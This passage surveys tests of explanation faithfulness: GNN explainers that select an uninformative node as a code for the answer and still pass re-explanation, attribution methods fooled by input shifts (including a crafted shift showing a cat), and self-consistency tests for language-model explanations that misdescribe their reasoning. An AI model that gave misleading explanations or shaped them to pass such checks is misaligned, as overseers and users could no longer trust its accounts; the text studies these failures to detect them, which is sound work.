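A very short and entirely misleading explanation can also meet it. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that work out the answer from one part of the graph and present another part as the explanation.

Their simplest example uses graphs of red and blue nodes, and the task is to tell whether there are more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. These say nothing about the class, because they are always there. Yet a network can classify every graph correctly with the following rule:

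- If there are at least as many red nodes as blue, the explainer selects the green node. Otherwise it selects the violet one.
- The classifier answers "not more blue" when it receives green and "more blue" when it receives violet.

The explainer works out the answer by counting, then selects a colour that encodes the answer for the classifier. A user would conclude that the decision depended on a green node instead of the count. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five designs, including SMGNN, GSAT and CAL, can achieve the lowest possible loss with explanations of this kind. Penalising size doesn't help, because a single node is already the smallest possible explanation.

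Re-explanation exposes such a network only when the explanation is the violet node. Given only the green node, the explainer counts zero red and zero blue nodes. A tie selects green, so the explainer picks the green node again, the answer stays the same, and the explanation passes. Given only the violet node, the explainer also counts zero of each, but the green node that the rule now requires is missing, so the explanation fails.

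One more instruction easily fixes that failure, though: if only one of the green and violet nodes is present, the explainer selects it. Every real graph contains both, so the network's behavior on the actual task doesn't change. But both explanations are now fixed points that leave the answer unchanged, so the self-consistency loss is zero. Training on that loss wouldn't push the network to stop using the code, and could even lead it to learn the extra instruction.

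Experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. Azzolin and colleagues trained three network designs to predict correctly while showing irrelevant nodes as explanations, such as background pixels for images of digits and punctuation for sentences. In 11 of 12 combinations of design and dataset, the explanations closely matched the nodes the networks were trained to show, and accuracy was mostly about the same as with normal training. The researchers then tested whether various measures of faithfulness would reject these explanations.

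One of those measures gives the network its explanation alone and checks whether the predicted class changes, which amounts to one round of re-explanation. The table compares it with a stricter test that the researchers propose, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). Each range covers the three designs:

| Data | Rejected when the class changed on the explanation alone | Rejected by EST |
|---|---|---|
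| Coloured nodes | 12–32% | 48–49% |
| Images of digits | 65–93% | 100% |
| Molecules | 21–70% | 94–97% |
| Sentences | 8–51% | 49–62% |

All of these explanations were bad, so a perfect test would have rejected 100%. The high figures for digits are less impressive than they look, because with ten classes, a network that guessed on such fragments would change its answer about nine times in ten. With the coloured nodes, the original rule would fail for violet and pass for green, so about half the explanations should fail if the classes are equally common, but the test rejected only 12% for two of the three designs. The trained networks apparently behaved more like the repaired rule, although nobody had trained them to pass this test. The researchers didn't report whether the masks also stayed the same.

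EST keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the original graph, and checks whether any combination changes the prediction. Suppose a graph has three red nodes and two blue ones, so the explanation is the green node. If the test adds back the violet node and both blue nodes but no red ones, blue nodes outnumber red ones, so the explainer selects the violet node and the prediction changes. The repaired rule fails in the same way, because the green and violet nodes are both present.

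The test can't try every combination in a large graph, so the researchers allowed 50 per explanation. Allowing more raised the rejection rate to about 65% in their example. EST may also reject a good explanation if one of the partial graphs is so strange that the network makes a mistake on it. The researchers accept this risk because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a deceived user.

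These explanations can also arise without being planted. Azzolin and colleagues trained networks in the normal way, with settings that favoured short explanations. An SMGNN classified 98.9% of the coloured graphs correctly while highlighting green and violet nodes. Another classified 87% of the digits correctly while highlighting the background. GSAT, however, highlighted the digits themselves, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations.

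The networks in Tai's experiments probably didn't rely on such codes, since their explanations mostly agreed well with the annotations. A user without annotations can't rule this out so easily, and comparing networks trained from different seeds may help more than re-explanation. Swapping green and violet in both the explainer and the classifier gives an equally accurate network, so two training runs could attach opposite meanings to the same node. Their explanations would then contradict each other, even if each passed re-explanation perfectly.

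Choosing β is therefore hard. Too little pressure leaves edges in the mask that the network doesn't need, and too much may shrink the mask to a code. EST detects only the second problem. On the sentences, GSAT returned the entire text as its explanation, and EST rejected none of these explanations.

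## Whether explanations should survive changes that do not matter

Besides re-explaining an explanation, a tester can make a change that should not matter and check that the explanation stays the same. It is fair to expect most feature attributions to pass this test if the change provably does not alter the model's function, but often unfair if the change is merely small, because a model can behave quite differently at two nearby points.

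### A small change to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a formula for stability that later work has built on. It takes the worst case among all inputs x′ within a distance ε of the original x:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the explanation for x, and the bars stand for the usual distance. The idea comes from Lipschitz continuity, a property of functions whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in their input.

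In the loan example, a £1,000 rise moves the applicant's income from 3 to 3.1 and its contribution from +3 to +3.1, so the ratio of the two changes is 1. Missed payments count double, so their ratio is 2. Even a correct attribution for a simple formula can therefore score above zero. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of L is ideal, and they use it only to compare explainers.

They want a low value because an explanation that is valid at a point should stay roughly the same nearby, and because people may want to use the explanation to predict what the model will do with similar inputs.

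In 2018, popular explainers did badly on this test. In one experiment, a network classified a photograph as a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. The explanation was a heatmap showing how steeply the output responded to each pixel. The researchers searched for a nearby image with a very different heatmap, and found one that looked almost identical to the original and had a probability of 0.7307. On handwritten digits, small changes to the image altered the explanations from every explainer they tried, and LIME's most of all.

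Some of LIME's instability may be sampling noise, which this formula magnifies. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.05, two inputs 0.001 apart can get a ratio of 50 from noise alone.

### A shift that the model cancels out

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested a change with no effect on the model's output at all. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 to 1 (full stroke). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network to compensate. Each unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w is its weights and b a constant. If the input becomes x + m, changing the constant to b − w·m gives

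w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

so every later step is unchanged. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3% and gave the same output for each digit, but several explainers gave different heatmaps. The researchers also tried adding a checkered pattern instead of a uniform shift. These are the results for six explainers:

| Explainer | Every pixel lowered by 1 | Checkered pattern added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | same | same |
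| Gradient × input | different | different |
| LRP | different | different |
| Integrated gradients from an all-zero image | different | different |
| Integrated gradients from an image of the lowest pixel value | same | different |
| PatternAttribution | same | same |

Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. After the shift, stroke pixels have a value of 0 and background pixels have a value of −1, so only background pixels can have nonzero scores.

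Integrated gradients fails for a more forgivable reason. An all-zero reference image is blank for the first network but solid stroke for the second, so the two heatmaps correctly measure contributions from different starting points. Similarly, if the bank recorded income relative to a national average of 2.5, the applicant's income would contribute +0.5 instead of +3, and both figures would be correct for their starting points.

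Shifting the reference along with the data solves this problem. If the reference x₀ also becomes x₀ + m, the difference between input and reference is still x − x₀, and integrated gradients gives the same explanation under any constant shift, including the checkered one. Using the lowest pixel value as the reference achieves this only when the shift is the same for every pixel.

The problem is more serious if someone exploits it. Kindermans and colleagues calculated a shift that would make gradient × input show a hand-drawn cat as the explanation for a digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared with every attribution method they tested except PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from how the data vary. They point out that the same manipulation would be much harder to spot in audio or text than in images.

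### Two networks that compute the same function

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that if two networks give the same output as each other on every input, their attributions should be identical too. They call this implementation invariance. Training may arrive at either network by chance, and they think the attributions should not depend on which one it reaches.

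Their example uses the function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks subtract the 1 at different points. This could make their outputs differ only when x₁ is below 1, but then both return 0. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both return 1.

DeepLIFT, which had perfect repeatability in the network-attack audit, gives f and g different attributions. It compares each unit's value with its value for a reference input, here (0, 0), and passes the ratios of these changes back through the network. In f, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the first inner unit rises by 2, and the sum and the output both rise by 1, so the contributions are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives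 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that LRP also fails this test, while SHAP and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) pass it. Explainers that only query the model's outputs, such as LIME, pass automatically because both networks give the same outputs, so passing is not evidence that they describe either network well.

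Whether an explanation should change with the model's implementation depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose one model calculates loan scores from a formula, and another has memorized the formula's score for every possible applicant. A feature attribution describes how the output depends on the inputs, so it should be the same for both. But someone who asks how each model reached its output should get two different answers, and a sparse autoencoder that found the same features in both would be misdescribing at least one of them.

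### Symmetries of the model

Some models are designed so that certain changes to the input do not affect the output. For example, an electrocardiogram shows the same heartbeat if the recording starts a moment later, and a suitably built model gives the same diagnosis. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, point out that how an explanation should respond to such a change depends on its type. A list of the training examples that most influenced the diagnosis should stay the same (invariance), while a heatmap over the signal should move with the signal (equivariance).

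They measure equivariance by averaging over the group G of all such transformations g:

Equiv(x) = (1/|G|) × Σ similarity[e(g·x), g·e(x)]

The researchers transformed an input and explained it, then explained the original input and transformed that explanation. They compared the two results using cosine similarity, so a perfect score is 1. Some groups of transformations were far too large to sum over in full (one kind of reordering had more than 10³² members), so the researchers sampled from them.

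Suppose a four-point signal has the heatmap (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0). If the signal moves one place to the right, the heatmap should become (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1). An explainer that returned the old heatmap would score only 0.09 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.11 for that shift.

In one of their examples, a network gave a picture of a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after a transformation, but the heatmap from Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based method related to SHAP, clearly changed. Their guarantees for heatmaps restrict the choice of reference input. This restriction makes sense because a black image, unlike most other reference images, looks the same after a shift.

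They also show that averaging explanations over several transformations makes any explainer more invariant, but, as with repeated runs, averaging doesn't correct a bias. A heatmap that gives every point the same value gets a perfect invariance score of 1 without any averaging, yet it contains no information about the model.

### Adding back the rest of the input

The next test is whether an explanation still supports the decision when more of the input is present. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) describes a model that classified a photograph as a goldfish, and gave the same answer from only the quarter of the image that SHAP scored highest. Restoring one more small patch changed the model's answer to axolotl.

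An explanation is stable in this sense if restoring any combination of removed features leaves the predicted class unchanged. This differs from the stability of explanations across similar inputs. This definition resembles the Extension Sufficiency Test for graph networks, which also adds back parts of the original input.

In the loan example, missed payments alone pass because the bank refuses the loan whether some, all or none of the other features are restored. They give a score of −4, and the most favourable of the eight combinations, restoring income and address, raises it only to −0.5. Debts alone give −2, which is also a refusal, but they fail because restoring the income of 3 raises the score to 1 and the bank lends.

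Checking every combination soon becomes impossible. If an image has 64 patches and the explanation keeps 16, the other 48 can be combined in 2⁴⁸ ways, or about 280 trillion. Multiplicative smoothing avoids this by changing the model. It makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature in each copy with probability λ and otherwise sets it to zero, then averages the model's predictions for the copies.

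Restoring a feature can then affect only the share λ of copies that keep it. The probability of any class can change by at most 1 in each of those, so by at most λ on average. In the worst case, one restored feature takes λ from the leading class and gives λ to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by 2λ. The class is therefore safe for up to

r = (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ

restored features, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities for the explanation alone. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 and λ = 1/8, r is 0.85 ÷ 0.25 = 3.4, so restoring any three patches can't change the answer. The same formula, with probabilities for the full image, gives the number of features outside the explanation that one can safely remove from it.

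The guarantee covers only small changes. Since the gap can't exceed 1, λ = 1/8 protects at most four patches, and a λ above 1/2 can't protect even one. A smaller λ protects more patches but hides more of the image from the model, so accuracy falls, especially for the older image network ResNet50. The formula is also conservative. When the researchers attacked the explanations directly to try to change the class, it often stayed the same with up to half of the input restored.

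The proof holds for any explanation method, including one that selects patches at random, as long as the smoothed model is confident about its input. The guarantee therefore applies to the model and doesn't show that the selected patches mattered. It also covers only the smoothed model, so a bank that uses the original model can't cite the guarantee in a refusal letter.

### When a faithful explanation has to change

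The best argument for these tests is that if a reason disappears under an irrelevant change, it was not the real reason. Suppose an applicant's explanation switches from missed payments to income because the bank stored the same data in another format. The model's output for the applicant is the same as before, so the switch must come from the explainer or from a reference that was not converted to the new format. The argument also holds for an input shift that the model cancels, a rebuilt network with the same outputs and an exact symmetry, at least when the explanation is about how the output depends on the input.

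A small change to the input is different because the model may treat the new input differently. The function f(x) = x² has a gradient of 2x. At x = 1 the gradient is 2 and at x = 1.1 it is 2.2, so L = 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2, and L is 2 at every other point too. An explainer that always gave a gradient of 1 would have L = 0, the best possible stability, but would be wrong everywhere except at x = 0.5. If we multiply the function by 50, the correct explainer's L rises to 100 and the constant explainer's stays at 0.

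One could reply that x² itself changes between those points, whereas the bull mastiff's probability hardly did. But equal outputs don't guarantee equal gradients. Consider

f(x) = 0.01 × sin(100x)

which is a ripple so shallow that the output never leaves the range from −0.01 to 0.01. At x = 0 and x ≈ 0.031, the output is exactly 0. The gradient is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second, so a correct gradient explanation reverses completely and has an L of at least 64. The heatmaps for the dog were gradients too. Their instability shows that the network's gradient changed sharply between the two images, and the explainer was right to report it.

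A gradient that reverses with imperceptible noise hardly explains why the network classified an image as a dog. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that a developer debugging a model may want the explanation to show its erratic behaviour, whereas someone who wants to understand both the model and the phenomenon it models needs to know which aspects of the input it uses consistently. For this second purpose, they say, the explanation may even have to be more stable than the model.

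Smoothing serves the second purpose well. Averaging the ripple's gradient over normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 shrinks its range from between −1 and 1 to about a hundredth of that. The same averaging leaves the gradient of x² at 2x, because the steeper slopes on one side cancel the gentler ones on the other. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that L for SmoothGrad can't exceed the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling σ halves this limit, but the explanation then describes a wider neighbourhood and less of what happens at the point itself.

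Another option is to make the model smoother. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove minimum levels of stability for SHAP and several other explainers, and these levels depend on how smooth the model is. The self-explaining networks that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed get their stability from training. When the concepts are simply the input features, the training penalizes

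‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

which is the gap between the model's true gradient and the weights it gives as its explanation. A network could compute x² as θ(x) × x with θ(x) = x, but its explanation would then understate the gradient by half. The penalty pushes the network towards functions whose weights barely change from one input to the next, so that the weights and the gradient agree. This ties stability to faithfulness, but at the possible cost of accuracy on data that need a more jagged function.

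### Measuring the change against the model's own

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, respond to the problem by comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour. Their relative output stability is

ROS(x) = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε_min)

taken over nearby inputs x′ with the same predicted class. The top is the relative change in the explanation. In the bottom, h is the model's raw output before it becomes a class, and ε_min is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Higher values mean less stability. A second version, relative representation stability, replaces the outputs with the relative change in the model's internal activations, since a model may reach the same class by different internal routes.

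For x², moving from 1 to 1.1 changes the gradient by 10% and the output by 0.21, so the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.48. The correct explainer no longer scores badly merely because the function is steep. But the constant explainer still gets a perfect 0, because the formula penalizes an explanation only for changing too much.

The ripple shows the opposite problem. Its output is the same at both points, so the denominator falls to ε_min. If that is 0.001, the correct gradient gets a very poor score of at least 2 ÷ 0.001 = 2,000.

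Measuring internal activations may help with the ripple, but it makes the score depend on the implementation. In the two ReLU networks above, raising x₁ from 3 to 3.1 changes the first hidden unit by 3.3% in f and by 5% in g. Integrated gradients gives both networks the same explanations, but if the first hidden layer is used as the internal representation, those explanations would appear 1.5 times as unstable for f as for g.

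Agarwal and colleagues tested six explainers and a random assignment of scores on three datasets, using 100 test cases with 50 slightly altered copies of each. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad beat the others by 12.7% on average, but some of this advantage is built in, because it averages explanations over noisy copies of the input. Giving every input the same scores would have beaten all seven methods and been a more revealing control than random scores.

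Tan's more recent *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* checks whether the prediction and the explanation react to the same parts of an image. The method hides random regions thousands of times and records how much each of the two changes. This gives two rankings of the regions, and the score is the correlation between them. A constant explanation can't score well because it reacts to nothing. Tan also applies the method to groups of the network's weights. But hiding regions has the same drawback as zeroing pixels, and an explanation could react to the right region but change in the wrong way.

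Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a less promising approach in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*. They average the cosine similarity of SHAP scores over pairs of texts with the same label, such as two positive film reviews. But one review may praise the acting and another the script, so faithful explanations should highlight different words. The cosine also compares scores entry by entry, although the third word of one review has no particular connection to the third word of another. They acknowledge that the score inherits noise from the explainer. Their additional paraphrase test is sounder, because a paraphrase is at least meant to keep the content the same.

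### When different explainers agree

Before agreement between explainers counts as evidence, Schuster and Boge require each one to have what they call explanation method robustness. Write z for an input together with the model's output, X(z) for its explanation, and d and d′ for suitable measures of distance. The explainer has to satisfy both of these conditions:

d′(z₁, z₂) < ε ⟹ d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

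d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′ ⟹ d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

Explanations must be similar for similar cases and different for different ones. A constant explainer, which gives every case the same explanation, scores well on the stability formulas but fails the second condition. Including the output in z also helps, because two similar inputs with very different outputs then no longer count as similar cases.

The conditions can still reject correct explanations. The ripple's gradient fails the first condition. The gradient of the bank's formula fails the second, because it is (1, −1, −2, 0.1) for every applicant. Schuster and Boge allow for some exceptions by requiring only that different cases rarely share an explanation, and they would loosen this further for known exceptions. But to know that every applicant should share one gradient, we must already know that the model is linear. Setting the tolerances therefore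 requires the kind of knowledge that we lack when we need the test.

Their claim about the order of the tests is also too strong. Suppose there are ten features, and two explainers each name the most important one correctly 40% of the time. Otherwise they pick one of the other nine at random. Either explainer would agree with itself on a second run only 20% of the time, so neither would pass a test of its own. Yet if the two agree with each other, the chance that they are right is

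0.4² / (0.4² + 9 × (0.6/9)²) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%

So agreement between two erratic explainers can be good evidence, provided that their errors are independent.

Agreement between two explainers can be worthless if they are not independent, even if both are perfectly consistent. If the same faulty reference leads both to the same wrong feature 60% of the time, they always agree and are right only 40% of the time. This could happen with the shifted digits, because gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients from an all-zero image all depend on where zero lies, and in some networks LRP is mathematically the same as gradient × input. Agreement among these methods would be little more evidence than a single result. Testing each explainer separately would reveal the problem only if the tests included a shift.

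Disagreement is ambiguous too, because two explainers can give different answers that each follow correctly from their own definitions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because raising it would raise the output and raising the 3 would not. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have risen. Schuster and Boge require the explainers to have the same goal, but a goal this broad isn't enough, since both methods here aim to divide the output among the inputs.

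Schuster and Boge present no new experiments and leave open how strongly passing their tests is associated with correctness. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) offers some evidence from logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple kinds of model for which the correct explanation is known. Of the three explainers it compared, LIME appeared to be the least stable, but its explanations were the closest to the correct ones. Discarding the least stable explainer before looking for agreement would have removed the most accurate of the three.

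## Checking a language model's explanation against its own answers

Sentences can't be subtracted from one another the way heatmaps can, and two self-explanations may give the same reason in different words. Researchers therefore compare a language model's explanation with its other answers. The first four tests below don't require access to the model's internals, so anyone who can send requests to the bank's chatbot could run them.

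### Asking again and looking for contradictions

The simplest test is to resubmit the loan application, ask the chatbot for the reason again and look for contradictions. "Missed payments" and "a history of paying late" are the same reason in different words, but the explanations contradict each other if the chatbot first says the income is too low and then says it is sufficient.

Varying the question can find contradictions that repetition would miss. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, tested a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model also explains each decision in words. Their search had four steps:

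1. They trained another model to work backwards from the first sentence and an explanation to the second sentence.
2. They took one of the original model's explanations and created statements that contradict it, for example by deleting a "not".
3. The backwards model turned each of these statements into a new second sentence.
4. They gave the original model the old first sentence with the new second one, and checked whether its explanation matched a contradictory statement word for word.

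In one case the first sentence described a man snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the model's explanation was that snowboarding is done outside. When it was "The guy is outside", the explanation was that snowboarding is not done outside.

The search started from 9,824 examples and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. The researchers read 100 of these pairs and judged that 82% involved realistic sentences, which suggests about 443 realistic contradictions, or one for every 22 examples. The true number is probably higher, since the search only detected contradictions with certain wording. But when the researchers looked for contradictions by hand, they found none. So a user who asks a few times and gets compatible answers has little evidence that the model's explanations are consistent.

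A contradiction doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that detects a dog in a picture when the question is about animals, but misses it when the question is about huskies. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" would then both be faithful explanations, and the fault would lie in how the model processes the picture. Something similar probably happened in their experiment, because their model chose its answer from the explanation alone. When it made the false statement about snowboarding, it also gave a wrong answer.

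### Turning the explanation into a new input

Suppose the chatbot explains a loan refusal by citing "two missed payments and debts of £20,000". A tester can submit a new application containing only those facts. If the chatbot approves it, the stated reasons were not sufficient for a refusal. This test is the closest verbal counterpart of re-explanation, with the tester's rewriting as the support function. However, it stops after one round and checks only the answer.

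*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) automated this for the same sentence-pair task. Many explanations followed a template such as "X is the same as Y", so the researchers used X and Y as the new pair. In one original pair, the first sentence described people talking outside a building and the second described them having a chat before going in to work. The model correctly answered that the first neither implied nor contradicted the second, but explained that talking doesn't mean having a chat. Given the new pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the first implied the second, so its stated reason did not lead it back to its original answer.

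They could convert only 39–45% of the explanations this way. According to their results table, the test exposed 8–10% of all explanations as unfaithful (up to 14% according to their text), or 17–24% of those they could convert.

In another task, the model had to choose which of two sentences violates common sense. The researchers then replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation. If the pair was "She drank a glass of gravel" and "She drank a glass of water", the new pair might be the gravel sentence and "Gravel is not a drink". The model should still pick the gravel sentence. Between 23% and 40% of explanations failed this test. Since the sentence that violates common sense is still present, the test doesn't show whether the explanation is sufficient by itself.

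An honest explanation can also fail this check, because explanations normally leave out whatever seems obvious. If an application lists two facts but no income, the chatbot might reasonably ask for more information instead of refusing.

### Editing the input

A third test changes the input and checks whether the explanation mentions the change. Suppose the chatbot approves an accountant's application, then refuses it when the tester inserts "part-time" before "accountant". The explanation for the refusal should mention part-time work. If it mentions only the applicant's debts, which are the same in both versions, the explanation fails the test.

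Atanasova and colleagues trained a helper model to find words that change a model's answer when inserted into its input. In one example, inserting "blue" into "A tall person in a suit" changed the answer to "contradiction", because the other sentence described a man in a black suit. The model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the colour.

The test found unmentioned insertions of this kind for up to 37% of examples on the sentence-pair task and up to 59% on a set of common-sense questions. These figures depend heavily on how many insertions the researchers tried. They tried four insertions from the helper model at each of four positions, plus the same number of random adjectives and adverbs, for a total of about 32 attempts per example. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of exposing a failure, 32 attempts would expose at least one in 62% of examples. Atanasova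 and colleagues rightly warn against treating their percentages as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reruns the test with 20 GPT-written insertions per example, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The test can also misjudge individual explanations. The word "part-time" might lead the chatbot to give more weight to the debts, in which case the explanation "debts" would be at least partly right but would still fail. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but did not check. An explanation that repeated the whole application, on the other hand, would always pass because it would mention every insertion.

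### Trying the model's own suggestion in a fresh session

The tester can also ask the model to propose the change. For example, the tester might tell the chatbot to edit the application just enough to get it approved, and the chatbot might delete the missed payments. The tester then submits the edited version in a fresh session, because in the original conversation the chatbot could approve the loan just to agree with its earlier reply. If the chatbot still refuses, it was wrong about what would change its decision.

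The tester can instead ask for a redaction, in which the chatbot blacks out everything it needed for its decision. The tester then submits what is left to a fresh session. If that session still refuses with the same confidence, the chatbot must have left in something it could use.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy developed tests of this kind in 2024. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these tests to score explanations and cites Madsen, Chandar and Reddy's conclusion that self-explanations are not always faithful to a model's reasoning.

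### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that all of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they only compare the model's outputs with one another and don't examine the process that produced them. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

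Self-consistency isn't enough to show that a model's explanation is true. Suppose a model has memorized its multiplication tables, but explains its answer of 56 for 7 × 8 as "I added up eight sevens". It gives the same explanation if we ask again, and it also answers 56 when asked "What do eight sevens add up to?" If we change the 8 to a 9, it answers 63 and explains that it added up nine sevens. The explanations pass all three checks, although the model recalled the answers without adding anything.

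Passing these tests is also provisional, since the next edit might expose an inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the tests to a police officer who may have to question a suspect for hours before the suspect's story breaks down. They would prefer something closer to a lie detector, which would examine the model's internal workings.

The claim that self-consistency is necessary is less certain. In the dog and husky example, both explanations were faithful even though they contradicted each other. Explanations need to be consistent only if the model's decisions are consistent too.

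### Comparing what the answer and the explanation draw on

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which needs no edits to the input. It uses SHAP to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of estimates.

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each output token, SHAP gives every input token j a score φⱼ, which is positive if j made that output token more likely and negative if it made it less likely. CC-SHAP first rescales these scores so that their absolute values add up to 1:

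rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|

It then averages rⱼ over all the tokens of the answer to get a list of contributions C(P), and over all the tokens of the explanation to get C(E). The final score is

CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance between C(P) and C(E)

which is the same as their cosine similarity. It is 1 if the answer and explanation draw on the input in the same proportions, and it can fall to −1.

Suppose the contributions of income, debts and missed payments to the chatbot's refusal are −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Income is negative because it made a refusal less likely. If the contributions to the explanation are 0.2, 0 and 0.6, the score is

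(−0.04 + 0 + 0.36) / (√0.44 × √0.40) ≈ 0.76

This example also shows that CC-SHAP can penalize a truthful explanation, because an input can lead a model to write a word without having led it to its decision. Income might contribute positively to the explanation because the chatbot wrote "despite a reasonable income, the missed payments were too serious", which would be a faithful account of income's role. Yet the score would be lower than the 0.95 the chatbot would get if income's contribution to the explanation were −0.2, as it was for the refusal.

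CC-SHAP has practical advantages. It gives a score instead of a pass or fail, and nobody has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its results also varied little when the researchers repeated it, whereas those of the other tests varied a lot because the model wrote a different explanation each time. The main drawback is that it takes about four minutes of computing time per example.

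### Eleven models, five tasks and little agreement

Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and seven earlier tests on 11 openly available models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. Several of the tests apply to a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Here are some of their results on the sentence-pair task, as the percentage of examples that passed:

| Test | What counts as a pass | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B chat | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
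|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited input | no unmentioned edit changes the answer | 65 | 52 | 12 | 58 |
| Suggested answer | the suggestion doesn't sway the model unnoticed | 1 | 38 | 1 | 100 |
| Reasoning cut short | answer changes | 53 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Reasoning replaced by dots | answer changes | 57 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake added to the reasoning | answer changes | 58 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Reasoning reworded | answer stays the same | 47 | 71 | 99 | 100 |

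LLaMA 2 7B was self-consistent in 1% to 65% of cases, depending on the test. Parcalabescu and Frank take such disagreements between tests as evidence that the tests don't measure faithfulness.

But some of the disagreement follows from how the tests define a pass. A model that never changes its answer must score 0% when a pass requires a change and 100% when a pass requires the same answer. GPT-2, an old and weak model, got exactly these scores. Falcon 7B came close, scoring 1% when its reasoning was cut short and 99% when it was reworded. Despite the opposite scores, the tests agree that these models mostly ignored their written reasoning.

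Disagreement among the tests also doesn't prove that all of them are wrong, since one could be right. But there is no special reason to think that one is CC-SHAP. Its scores rarely went above 0.25 or below −0.25, so either almost all the explanations were poor or we shouldn't expect the answer and explanation to match so closely. The highest score across the three tasks in the main results was 0.35, for GPT-2 on a task where its accuracy was no better than guessing.

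Models trained for chat mostly scored higher on self-consistency than the base models they were built from, though Falcon was an exception. Self-consistency showed no clear relation to model size. Of the earlier tests, the one that edits the input agreed with CC-SHAP most often.

The choice of test also mattered in newer work by Dhaini and colleagues, who used two measures of faithfulness to select which of a model's explanations to show it as examples when it answers new questions. The measures often disagreed substantially, which changed which explanations were selected and how much they helped. Choosing the explanations rated most faithful gave only small gains on average.

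### Can a reader predict what the model will do?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes CC-SHAP as assuming that if an explanation is faithful, feature importance will match for the answer and the explanation. The "despite a reasonable income" example shows how that assumption can fail.

They also define faithfulness differently, as the extent to which reading an explanation makes someone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. By this definition, "I added up eight sevens" would be a faithful explanation from the model that has memorized 7 × 8, since it helps a reader predict the model's answers correctly. Parcalabescu and Frank would disagree, because the explanation misdescribes the process. The better definition depends on the purpose. A loan applicant mostly needs to know what would change the decision, while someone looking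 for hidden reasoning needs to know how the model reached it.

To test prediction, Mayne and colleagues took real records from seven datasets, including heart patients, employees and moral dilemmas. A model answered a yes-or-no question about one record and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar record that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs and measured the normalized simulatability gain:

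NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

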